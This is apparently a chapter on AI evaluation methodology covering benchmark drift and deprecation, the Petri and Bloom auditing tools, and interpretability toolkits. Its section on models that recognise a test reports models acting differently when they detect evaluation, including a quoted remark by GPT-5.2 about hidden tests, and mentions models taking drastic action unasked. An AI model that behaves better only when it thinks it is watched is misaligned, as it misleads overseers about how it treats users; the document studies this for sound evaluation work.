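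In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For each year, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the period. The score of GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in language and culture.

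I think most of GPT-4o's drop in F1 comes from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample, not from changes in language. One of the smaller models apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. F1 drops when hateful posts are rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flagged posts. GPT-4o's 2017 results correspond to catching about 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging about 30% of the others. With the same rates in 2022, its F1 would have been about 0.64, so the change in the mix of posts could account for roughly three-quarters of the fall.

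The study's other experiment avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaced one word of the first with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences should get the same label, but 6 of the 20 models gave them different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. This is better evidence that new vocabulary confuses models, although it doesn't show what happens when a concept changes.

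Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on these two tests with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, so a good rank on a fixed benchmark didn't predict a good rank on the newer material. But with only 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and two extend above 0.3. The fixed benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.36 on average. The study gives a reason to distrust old hate-speech benchmarks, but it doesn't show how misleading they are.

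A maintainer can check for concept shift by having several people relabel a sample of old items without seeing the original labels. If they agree with each other but not with the original labels, the concept has probably changed, or the original labels were wrong from the start. Relabeling can't reveal expressions missing from the benchmark, so someone also has to collect recent examples.

### Models that recognise a test

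A behavioural test can mislead even when its items are fresh, its key is correct and its concept is up to date, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Something like this happened in the SWE-bench case. While working on the task with the unstated setting, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior", and planned its fix accordingly. This mostly inflates the score in a coding test, but in a test of honesty or obedience to rules it could hide the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

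Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a quarter of the test items, the measured rate is 0.75 × 4%, or 3%. If the next version recognises three-quarters of them, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer might report a threefold improvement in safety, although the model's behaviour towards users hasn't changed. Adding items or repeating runs would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

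Contamination checks don't detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it can recognise the style of a test from items it has never seen. Evaluators read the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, ask it directly whether it thinks a task is a test, or compare its behaviour on similar tasks with and without signs of monitoring. Remarks in the reasoning give at best a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. A direct question may itself suggest that the task is a test. The comparison is the most useful method because it measures whether behaviour changes, but the tasks without signs of monitoring have to be convincing.

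Results from these methods are hard to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban use a recent study of several models to illustrate why claims about test recognition need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. A statement that a model "recognises 60% of tests" means little without the rate at which it mistakes real requests for tests. If that rate is 55%, the model can barely tell the two apart, but if it is 2%, a low rate of bad behaviour on the test is weak evidence about how the model treats real users.

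## Refreshing, replacing or retiring a benchmark

The maintainer of a faulty benchmark can correct a few items, shut the whole thing down, or do something in between. The options run from the least disruptive to the most:

| Option | Fault it cures | Main cost | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | Wrong answers, faulty scorers | Expert review | Possible if the old answers can be marked again |
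| Add harder items | Saturation | Writing and checking the items | Possible on the old items alone |
| Rotate hidden items | Leaks | A secret reserve, and someone to run every test | Approximate, since sets differ in difficulty |
| Write new items on a schedule | Leaks, outdated concepts | Permanent staff | Only between models that took the same edition |
| Generate tests afresh | Leaks, slow development | Model use, and human checks of the marking | Only with the same settings and the same supporting models |
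| Replace the benchmark | A flawed design | A whole new benchmark | Lost, unless some models take both |
| Retire it | Misleading scores | A notice and an archive | Old scores remain as a record |

### Correcting and adding items

The maintainer can rescore the models' saved answers without rerunning the models if only the answer key or the scorer was wrong. If the wording of a question changes, every model has to answer it again.

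Fixing a benchmark's scorer can reorder a leaderboard even if the questions stay the same. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that the scorer for MATH-Hard, one of the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, had rejected correct answers because of their format. According to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the company re-evaluated 3,751 submissions. The average MATH-Hard score rose by only 4.66 points, but some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, presumably because the fault had penalized some models' answer formats much more than others'.

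Adding harder items can help a benchmark distinguish between the best models again, but the new results shouldn't simply be averaged with the old ones. Suppose a model scores 95% on 200 old items and 20% on 100 new ones. Its combined score is 70%, which looks like a sharp drop from last year's 95%. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this and keeps results on the old items comparable over time.

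### Hidden and scheduled items

MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts from its chatbot safety benchmark, AILuminate, secret and publishes another 12,000 for practice. In Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions that Google released in November 2026, 432 of the 544 prompts are hidden (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden items can also reveal leaks, but only if the benchmark has many items. If a chatbot breaks AILuminate's rules in about 2% of replies, a gap of roughly 0.35 percentage points between the two halves would be statistically significant. On Humanity's First Exam, which has 112 public prompts, the gap would have to be about 6 points for a model that scores around 90%. The best models already score 96% to 98%, so they could memorise every public prompt without producing a detectable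 gap.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from spotting mistakes in a benchmark, as with FrontierMath, and a hidden test set also becomes less secret as it is used. Testing a model through a company's online service sends that company the hidden prompts, though not the answers. A reserve is therefore useful, because MLCommons can swap fresh prompts into the secret set. Its grading makes the swap less disruptive. Harder prompts would raise the violation rates of both the chatbot and the reference models, so the ratio between them might hardly change.

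Other maintainers write new items on a schedule, as LiveBench's do for general capabilities. New questions prevent memorisation but don't guarantee that a test can separate the leading models, as LiveBench's tightly bunched top scores showed.

Scores also become harder to compare over time, because a model tested in March and one tested in June may have answered different questions. A maintainer can carry some items over from one edition to the next to measure how much harder the new ones are, but the carried-over items have had the most time to leak.

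Humanity's First Exam gets new material from the public through a contest open until 15 December 2026. The contest offers prizes of merchandise worth $50,000 in total for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning questions to help shape future versions.

### Changing the measure instead of the items

A saturated benchmark may need only a stricter scoring rule. Kelly and colleagues, who built Humanity's First Exam, compared two rules on 12 models. Scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% when a model had to succeed at least once in repeated tries, which made the test useless for ranking. When the rule instead required a model to be right every time across four related prompts, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

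Requiring several correct answers in a row widens small differences between models. If errors are independent, a 2-point gap between models that are right 99% and 97% of the time grows to about 7.5 points when they must answer correctly four times in a row. An evaluator who has saved several runs per item can apply the stricter rule to old models without running them again, so their results can still be compared with those of newer models.

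But the rule also magnifies the effect of faults in the test, because one wrong answer in the key makes a model that answered correctly fail a whole family of four prompts. Five wrong answers among the 544 prompts could make a perfect model fail five of the 136 families and score about 96%.

For a safeguard test, the strict rule is arguably the better one from the start, because attackers can keep retrying.

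### From a behaviour to a test: Petri and Bloom

Language models can write and run the whole test, which saves a team from writing new items by hand. Anthropic built two open-source tools for this, on the grounds that hand-made evaluations take a long time to develop and then leak or become too easy. Petri, released in October 2025, explores how a model behaves across many situations. Bloom, released that December, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

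With Petri, a researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to test. An "auditor" model plays the user and makes up the replies from any tools, such as a company's email system. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception.

With Bloom, the researcher doesn't need to write the situations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

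1. *Understanding.* A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and explains what to look for. For "delusional sycophancy", the description says that an AI goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality.
2. *Ideation.* A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, such as a user who believes in a telepathic link with a pet. Each scenario specifies the user, the setting and the tested model's instructions.
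3. *Rollout.* A model acts out each scenario with the model being tested, playing the user and the tools. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. *Judgment.* A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The headline figure, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues produced tests of four behaviours this way in a few days and ran them on 16 models. Each test had 100 conversations, and they generated each one three times to see how much the results varied.

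The researchers checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, the highest of the models they tried. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so Opus is probably a decent judge overall. But the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to show much about how well it judges any one of them. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus and another Claude model, which probably inflates both models' correlations.

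Correlation is also an incomplete check for a tool that counts scores above a cutoff. A judge that marked every transcript one point too high would rank them perfectly but turn every 6 into a 7, inflating the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues looked at this and found that Opus agreed with humans most often about very low and very high scores, and that the few large disagreements showed no consistent pattern. A team measuring a new behaviour should still label some of its own transcripts, especially near the cutoff.

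A second check tested whether Bloom could distinguish models instructed to display unusual traits, such as flattery, from the same models without those instructions. The judge couldn't see the instructions. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model displayed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong trait, but it doesn't show that a difference of a few points between two ordinary models is meaningful.

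### What generated tests depend on

A generated test is fresh, but its score depends on the models that write, act out and mark it. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that such evaluations inherit the judge's biases and failures. The other roles matter just as much. For example, one of the ten traits was a tendency to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, the model with this trait scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model on the 10-point scale, compared with around 6 points higher when other models acted them out.

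Settings can change a ranking too. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favour themselves when asked to judge neutrally, and repeated this at different levels of reasoning effort for the evaluating model. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement. *W* was only 0.38, too low to rule out chance agreement among so few models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased at every level of effort, so that finding looks fairly solid, unlike the order of the other three.

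Petri's scores can also change when its library of situations does. The library began with 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. Suppose 20 of the original seeds test for deception, a model deceives on all 20, and none of the new seeds tests for it. The model's average deception score falls from 0.18 to 0.11 although its behaviour hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models. To compare them, it used two auditor models and three judge models, drawn from three companies in total. This reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of quirks they share.

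The same update was meant to make the tests harder to recognise. It included rewritten seeds and a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of test recognition by a median of 47%. They also lowered the rate at which several models took drastic action unasked. Judging from the transcripts, some models seem not to have noticed the opportunity to act, because the more realistic scenarios surrounded it with routine material. Somebody comparing scores across the two versions could easily mistake the lower rate for an improvement in the models.

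Bloom is a poor choice for most capability tests because its judge can't reliably determine whether a difficult proof or program is correct. Its tools are simulated, so it also can't show what a model would do when its actions have real effects.

Anthropic no longer maintains Petri. On 7 May 2026 (Signal and Syntax, 2026), it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic wants Petri to be independent of any AI developer so that others will trust its results. Version 3.0 includes Bloom, and an add-on called Dish can test a model inside the real software it is used with. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

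An evaluation tool with independent maintainers can still depend on AI companies' models. The sample commands in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* use Claude models to write the scenarios, run the conversations and judge them. Users can choose other models, but if a company withdraws a judge model, nobody can exactly repeat the measurements made with it. Meridian Labs advises citing results with the full configuration. Saving the generated scenarios and reusing them for every model in a comparison also makes sense, though they will then become outdated like ordinary benchmark items.

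Judges can also refuse to score a transcript. According to Meridian Labs, this used to cause an error that stopped the test, but since version 3.0.6 Petri saves the transcript without a score. Evaluators should count the missing scores, because the transcripts a judge refuses to score may well be the worst ones.

### How hard a replacement should be

When the whole design is out of date, the maintainer needs a new benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual design for reasoning tests no longer works. Those tests used text-only tasks that took experts a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and were within human experts' ability. Epoch suggests giving up at least one of these four features. In one test, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models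 scored around 40%. Other options include using human judges, as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did for AI solutions, and setting unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. All of these cost more than a list of questions with an answer key.

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, advises making new benchmarks extremely hard. According to El Filali and Bedar, he considers a benchmark already obsolete if the best model starts at 80%, and prefers a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. He even recommends aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero.

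Such a test should last longer, but at first it provides almost no information. A model that can solve 0.5% of such questions will score zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time, and one that can solve 1% will still score zero about 37% of the time. The test can't track progress until models can solve a reasonable number of questions, and AI is improving so fast that the useful period after that could be short.

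The advice is even worse for ruling out a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out a real attack. If the test is so hard that a model capable of the attack would pass only 10% of the time, and no other model would pass, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 18%. A test for this purpose should be somewhat easier than the dangerous task itself. For tracking progress, a mixture of difficulties is probably best.

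Low starting scores can also be partly an artefact of how the questions were selected. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 objects to this kind of filter. Suppose a model gets 70% of the candidate questions right and the benchmark's author keeps only the 30% it got wrong. That model then scores 0% at launch. If its errors were pure chance, an equally good new model would score 70%, which would look like enormous progress. As shash42 acknowledges, real errors aren't pure chance, but some part of them usually is. The author can estimate that part with little extra work by running the original model again on the questions it failed.

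Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter for Humanity's First Exam. They kept a question if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Tasks can also be hard for the wrong reasons. Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench for over a year, lists "clerical difficulty" among the common faults. shash42 worries more about shortcuts, and recommends asking before launch what a model would have to learn to score 90%. PostTrainBench, for instance, gives an agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small model. Epoch AI recommends it as a benchmark with no human ceiling. shash42 replies that the best agents mostly find a recent, stronger model and train the small one on its published reasoning, which can't work for the most advanced models because there is no stronger model to copy. Both may be right, since a benchmark can leave room for higher scores and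 still measure something other than what it was designed to measure.

### The deprecation framework

A benchmark that has a successor often stays in use. *Deprecation* is a public notice that people should no longer use a benchmark, or part of it, for current models. San Joaquin and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in July 2025, with seven possible grounds. They include saturation, contamination, a high rate of wrong reference answers and *semantic drift* (another name for concept shift), along with:

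- *Statistical bias.* The mix of items rewards a trick, such as calling every case normal in a test where abnormal cases are rare.
- *Task obsolescence.* Nobody needs the task any more, or models have effectively solved it. Their example is making words from a bag of letters as a test of reasoning models.
- *Invalidated assumptions.* The test simplifies something that now matters. Finding one fact in a long document, for example, is a poor stand-in for combining several.

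Statistical bias and contamination may call only for partial deprecation, in which the maintainer repairs or drops the affected items. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions usually call for full deprecation. Wrong answers can call for either, depending on how many there are. The criteria have no thresholds by design, and the paper that proposes them compares them to case law, so two careful reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same benchmark.

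Saturation alone seems a weak reason to retire a safety test. El Filali and Bedar describe another use for benchmarks, which is to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A refusal test on which every model scores 99% is no use for ranking models, but a sudden fall to 90% would be an important warning. The developer can keep running the test in routine checks after it is dropped from the leaderboard.

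The procedure has three phases. During *assessment*, the benchmark's developers or an outside body use the criteria to review the evidence and decide between partial and full deprecation. During *reporting*, they publish the reasons, a timetable, alternatives and instructions for interpreting old results. During *notification*, they post the notice where the benchmark originally appeared, mark it in catalogues and contact the main users. An outside body can act alone if, for example, the developers have run out of money and don't reply, but it should let them appeal.

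San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office keep deprecation lists for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Office would review developers' reported scores, consult experts and, where necessary, run tests itself. It would then alert national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline. Private evaluators already flag benchmarks less formally. Artificial Analysis keeps a list of "Legacy Evaluations", and Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but neither can require a developer to do anything.

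A deprecation list would itself need upkeep. The paper includes a fictional notice that withdraws part of the original SWE-bench as of November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores three months after that date.

### A sample notice

The Larkfield Refusal Test is an invented benchmark of 600 harmful requests: 300 about fraud, 200 about weapons and 100 that involve hate speech. Its developers might issue this notice:

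| Field | Notice |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Larkfield Refusal Test, version 1.2 |
| Issued by | The developers, with a contact address |
| Decision | Partial deprecation: the 100 hate-speech requests |
| Reason | Semantic drift. Three reviewers relabelled the requests without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other, but not with the original label, on 31 of the 100. |
| Timetable | Announced 1 February 2027, effective 1 May 2027 |
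| Replacement | Version 2.0, with the other 500 requests unchanged. Use a recent hate-speech test alongside it. |
| Old results | Recalculate them from the fraud and weapons requests. Don't compare old totals with version 2.0. |
| Archive | Researchers can request the old items from the contact address. |
| Next review | 1 November 2027 |

The line about old results matters because an old total isn't enough to work out a model's score on the new version, which drops the 100 hate-speech requests. Suppose two models each refused 540 of the original 600 requests, or 90%. The first failed to refuse 40 hate-speech requests and 20 others, so it scores 480 out of 500, or 96%, on the new version. The second failed to refuse 5 hate-speech requests and 55 others, so it scores 89%. Anyone who saved only the totals would have to test both models again.

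### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, an influential ranking of models that anyone can download, was replaced, corrected and retired in less than a year. In mid-2024, models were approaching human performance on its tests, so the company switched to harder tests. The new ranking was very different from the old one, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

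In a discussion titled *Archive of the last leaderboard*, one user complained that the old results, which their work depended on, had vanished. The maintainers replied that they had explained where to find the results in both the announcement and the documentation, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* was still online over a year later. But people were used to finding everything on the leaderboard's own page, and they assumed that anything missing from it had been deleted. This is a good reason to put the notice where users already look.

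The MATH-Hard correction followed in February 2025. On 14 March, burtenshaw wrote in a post on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and directed readers to community leaderboards, listing Chatbot Arena first. Chatbot Arena's scores couldn't continue the old series because it ranks models by which answers people prefer, whereas the old leaderboard used fixed tests.

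## Choosing an interpretability toolkit and keeping it working

An interpretability experiment may keep working for years on its original model. But researchers also want to study new models, and a library written for earlier architectures may not load them. When the maintainers add support for the new models, the update can change the numerical results of old experiments.

### One small experiment

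Activation patching, the swap between "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", takes only a few lines of code. In version 3 of TransformerLens, with the small open model GPT-2, it looks roughly like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
france = model.to_tokens("The capital of France is", prepend_bos=True)
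italy = model.to_tokens("The capital of Italy is", prepend_bos=True)

before, _ = model.run_with_cache(italy)
_, saved = model.run_with_cache(france)

def swap(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 4] = saved["blocks.6.hook_in"][:, 4]
    return activation

after = model.run_with_hooks(italy, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_in", swap)])
```

The code runs both prompts and saves the activations from the France run. It then runs the Italy prompt again and swaps in one saved activation at position 4, the country's name. (Position 0 is a marker for the start of the text.) It makes the swap at the input to block 6, halfway through GPT-2's twelve blocks, or layers.

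Swapping only one position is important because replacing the activations at every position would give the later blocks exactly the same input as in the France run. The model would then have to give the same answer, and the experiment would show nothing.

To measure the effect, the researcher looks at the raw scores, or *logits*, that the model gives to possible next words. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is −3 on the Italy prompt, 4 on the France prompt and 2.6 after the swap. Then

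share of the gap closed = (2.6 − (−3)) ÷ (4 − (−3)) = 0.8

So about 80% of the effect of changing the country passes through that one place in the model.

### Which tool for which job

TransformerLens uses the same names for corresponding parts of many models, so code written for one model needs few changes to run on another. Users run the models on their own hardware, which makes the library most convenient for small and medium-sized models.

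NNsight can run the same experiment on any network written in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. NDIF, the research project behind NNsight, keeps large models loaded on its own servers. Researchers can send experiments to these shared servers, so they can study a model with 70 billion parameters without owning the machines to run it. NNsight normally uses each model's own names for its parts, but the add-on nnterp provides a common set of names across models.

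SAELens, by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), trains and loads sparse autoencoders. With a good autoencoder, the researcher might switch off a single direction that seems to stand for France instead of replacing the whole activation. The open library circuit-tracer draws an *attribution graph*, a map of which internal features contributed to the answer "Paris" and by what route. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it now works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if the user writes a simple mapping. It also needs *transcoders*, small networks that imitate parts of the model, which someone has to train first.

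Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features, change them and generate attribution graphs without writing code, but only for the models it hosts.

| Tool | Best for | Maintainer | Releases and recent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Detailed experiments on models that fit on the user's hardware | Jonah Larson, with Bryce Meyer | 3.0 in April 2026; new adapters since |
| NNsight | Unusual designs, and large models through NDIF | NDIF | 0.6.3, with a faster version in development |
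| SAELens | Training and using sparse autoencoders | David Chanin | Version 6; a benchmark with synthetic data in April 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs | Michael Hanna and others | 0.3.1 in January 2026; support for more transcoders in April |
| Neuronpedia | Exploring hosted models in a browser | Johnny Lin and others | New engine in August 2026; new tools in October |

A toolkit's speed matters mainly when it has to process many prompts. In its developers' tests, *vLLM-Lens*, a newer tool, was 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens on one task, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3 and 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers. The developers ran the comparison on the same computers they had optimised the tool for, and they expect the next version of NNsight to be about as fast on a single machine.

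The best toolkit can change within months. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was running several models on NNsight. By 31 August its developers had built their own engine to run all of the site's work. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that the engine offers 34 standard hook points and handles over 40 times as much work as Transformers on one large model. While comparing its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, the developers found that several tools gave wrong results. A researcher with a surprising finding should therefore try to reproduce it in a second tool before looking for a deep explanation.

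### How TransformerLens fell behind

After Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team, he found few open tools for studying the inside of a model, so he created TransformerLens. He borrowed heavily from the interface of Garcon, a tool Anthropic used internally.

Versions 1 and 2 contained a single general-purpose transformer, the standard design for language models. To add a new architecture, a contributor had to rewrite its computation to fit this transformer. Researchers could then use the same analysis code on every supported model, but each rewrite took a lot of work and could introduce small mistakes. A model with a slightly wrong normalisation step may still write fluent English, so users might not notice that its activations differ from the original's.

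In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer recounts that missing models were among users' most common complaints by 2024. He listed three possible remedies: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plug-ins, and configurations that share more code. He thought it very likely that none would be the solution. Two years later, version 3.0 used the wrapper. Users can also register support for a new architecture from outside the library, which is close to the plug-in idea.

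Larson (2026) announced the release of *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, runs models with Hugging Face's own code and adds hooks to it. An *adapter* for each architecture specifies where the library can find the model's parts. The Llama adapter, for example, identifies `self_attn` as the attention module and `input_layernorm` as the normalisation step before it. Adapters also hold settings and rules for rearranging the weights.

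One adapter works for every model with the same architecture, so adapters for 48 architectures covered about 9,000 models at release. Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families.

### What the adapter tests can miss

A supported model may not have been tested. The library lists support and verification separately, and at release the maintainers were still verifying the listed models.

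TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* asks contributors to run the wrapped model side by side with the original. The main tests have four phases. They check that:

1. the outputs match Hugging Face's;
2. the hooks work;
3. the weights behave correctly after the optional processing;
4. the model writes sensible text.

The first phase needs two copies of the model in memory. At four bytes per parameter, the two copies take 56 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters and 800 GB for one with 100 billion, so contributors mostly test small models. They tested the adapter for MiniMax-M2, which has over 100 billion parameters, on a tiny copy with random weights. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes in how components are connected, because the arithmetic should match for any weights, but it can miss problems that appear only in the full-sized model.

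Wrapping the original code also doesn't eliminate all rewriting. Hugging Face's code doesn't provide some values that researchers want, such as the pattern of attention between words, in a convenient form, so the wrapper recomputes them. This can introduce errors. According to the code history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, contributors adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 with help from Claude Fable 5 found that the recomputed attention encoded word order incorrectly, which moved the output scores by up to 13.6. An error that large in the gap between two words' scores would change their relative odds by a factor of about 800,000.

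They also found a more general bug that left the wrappers stuck in training mode, in which some models randomly switch off part of the attention computation. The same prompt could therefore give different results on different runs. The contributors fixed both problems, but experiments run before the second fix might be worth repeating.

Wrapping also brings a new dependency on Hugging Face's Transformers library. In January 2026, *transformers 5.0.0* announced the library's first major version in five years and a plan for weekly minor releases. By 29 October the library had reached version 5.22, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The TransformerLens maintainers had to adapt to version 5, which moved some settings and changed the shape of some outputs. Wrapped models inherit such changes, from which the old rewritten models were partly insulated. Researchers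 should therefore pin the version of Transformers as well as that of TransformerLens.

The adapters still seem the better design. Contributors can check both a rewritten model and a wrapped one against Hugging Face's original, but a rewrite replaces the whole computation, so more can go wrong. Adapters are also much quicker to write, and quick support was what users lacked most.

### The upgrade trap

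The old loader, HookedTransformer, changed a model's weights by default, while the new loader leaves them as Hugging Face supplies them. The same model can therefore give identical answers to every prompt under both loaders but have different internal values.

One of the old changes was to *centre* the output scores, which means subtracting their average from each of them. Suppose a model has only two possible next words:

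| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5 | 3 |
| Centred scores | 1 | −1 |
| Probabilities, either way | 88% | 12% |

The first word's probability is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e³) with the raw scores and e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁻¹) with the centred ones. Both equal 0.88, because subtracting 4 from every score divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁴. The gap between the scores also stays at 2, so the France and Italy experiment gives the same result with either loader.

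An experiment that uses one score by itself can give different results depending on whether the scores are centred. Suppose patching raises the raw scores of two words from 5 and 3 to 7 and 5. The first word's raw score has risen by 2, which looks like an effect, but its centred score is still 1 and its probability hasn't changed. A replication that used the new loader and raw scores could report an effect where the original study correctly found none.

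The old loader also centred the weights that write into the *residual stream*, the running total of activations that passes from block to block. If a position's activations are 5 and 3, their combined length is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8. After centring they are 1 and −1, with a length of about 1.4. A monitor that raises an alarm above 3 would go off with one loader but not the other. GPT-2's answers don't change, because its next normalisation step subtracts the average anyway. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which doesn't subtract the average. For these models, TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* tells users to turn off the centring of weights after folding.

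The third change *folded* the normalisation into the weights that follow it. For example, if normalisation multiplies a value by 2 and the next step multiplies it by 3, the old loader stored a single weight of 6. An input of 1.5 gives 9 with both loaders, but a researcher who reads the value between the two steps gets 3 from the new loader and 1.5 from the old one.

The same problem affects anything trained on activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on centred activations may work poorly on raw activations from the same model.

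### Compatibility mode and renamed hooks

Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading a model applies the old processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends this for older code that measures activation lengths or calculates how much each part of the model contributed to an output score, but advises against it when comparing results with Hugging Face's. The function changes the loaded weights, so the researcher should call it only once and reload the model to undo it.

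Many hooks also have new names. For example, the hook for the residual stream entering the first block was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. According to the migration guide, they work as soon as the model loads, but according to the page on compatibility mode, they work only after the user turns that mode on. Turning it on with `no_processing=True` makes the old names available without changing the weights.

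A new name can also point to the wrong quantity. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the replacement for two old hooks, one for what attention adds to the residual stream and one for the total after the addition. It can't match both, because if attention adds 2 to a stream value of 10, the old hooks would return 2 and 12. A researcher should check the values before replacing either name.

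Hooks with the same name can read different activations in different models. In compatibility mode, some hooks read the residual stream before attention in most models, but after attention in designs such as OLMo 2, which normalise at a different point. A researcher comparing the two kinds of model could mistake this mismatch for a difference in how they process language.

The old loader works throughout version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version and may remove the old hook names at the same time.

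### Upgrading an old experiment

If nobody plans to extend an experiment, the safest choice is to keep its old software environment and leave it alone. Otherwise, the following order makes it easier to find the cause of any difference:

1. In the old environment, record the exact versions of TransformerLens, Transformers, PyTorch and the model. Run a few prompts and save the output scores, the activations the experiment uses and the final result.
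2. Install version 3 in a separate environment and run the experiment with the old loader. If the results have already changed, the new loader isn't the cause. Projects from version 1 may need code changes at this point, because that version didn't reliably preserve old features.
3. Load the same model with the new loader, without compatibility mode, and compare its output scores with those of the plain Hugging Face model. Use 32-bit precision and the basic ("eager") attention setting on both sides, and start with a single token. This tests the adapter.
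4. Turn on compatibility mode and compare the activations with the saved ones, layer by layer. The first layer that differs shows where to look.
5. If only the processed weights differ, switch the processing steps on one at a time until the difference appears.
6. Rerun the whole experiment and compare the final result.
7. Only then switch to the new hook names, or to raw weights if the experiment doesn't need the old processing. Repeat the comparison after each change.

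Small differences are normal because computers round numbers. For the third step, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* treats a largest difference below 0.00005 as typical and one of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. To tell rounding from a bug, the researcher can repeat the comparison in 64-bit precision. A difference caused by rounding shrinks by a factor of about 100 million, while one caused by a bug stays about the same size.

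The comparison with Hugging Face won't detect a change in the Transformers library, because both sides use the same installed copy and are affected equally. Such a change shows up only in a comparison with the results saved in the first step.

### What open tools can't reach

All of these tools need access to the model's weights, or to a server that lets the researcher read and change activations. Companies that keep their weights private normally don't offer outsiders such a server. A user can send the Italy prompt to a closed model and read its answer, but can't swap in an activation from the France prompt.

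The difficulty of studying large open models is now largely one of engineering and money. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified a standard server program and applied interpretability methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose weights are secret, however much hardware they have.

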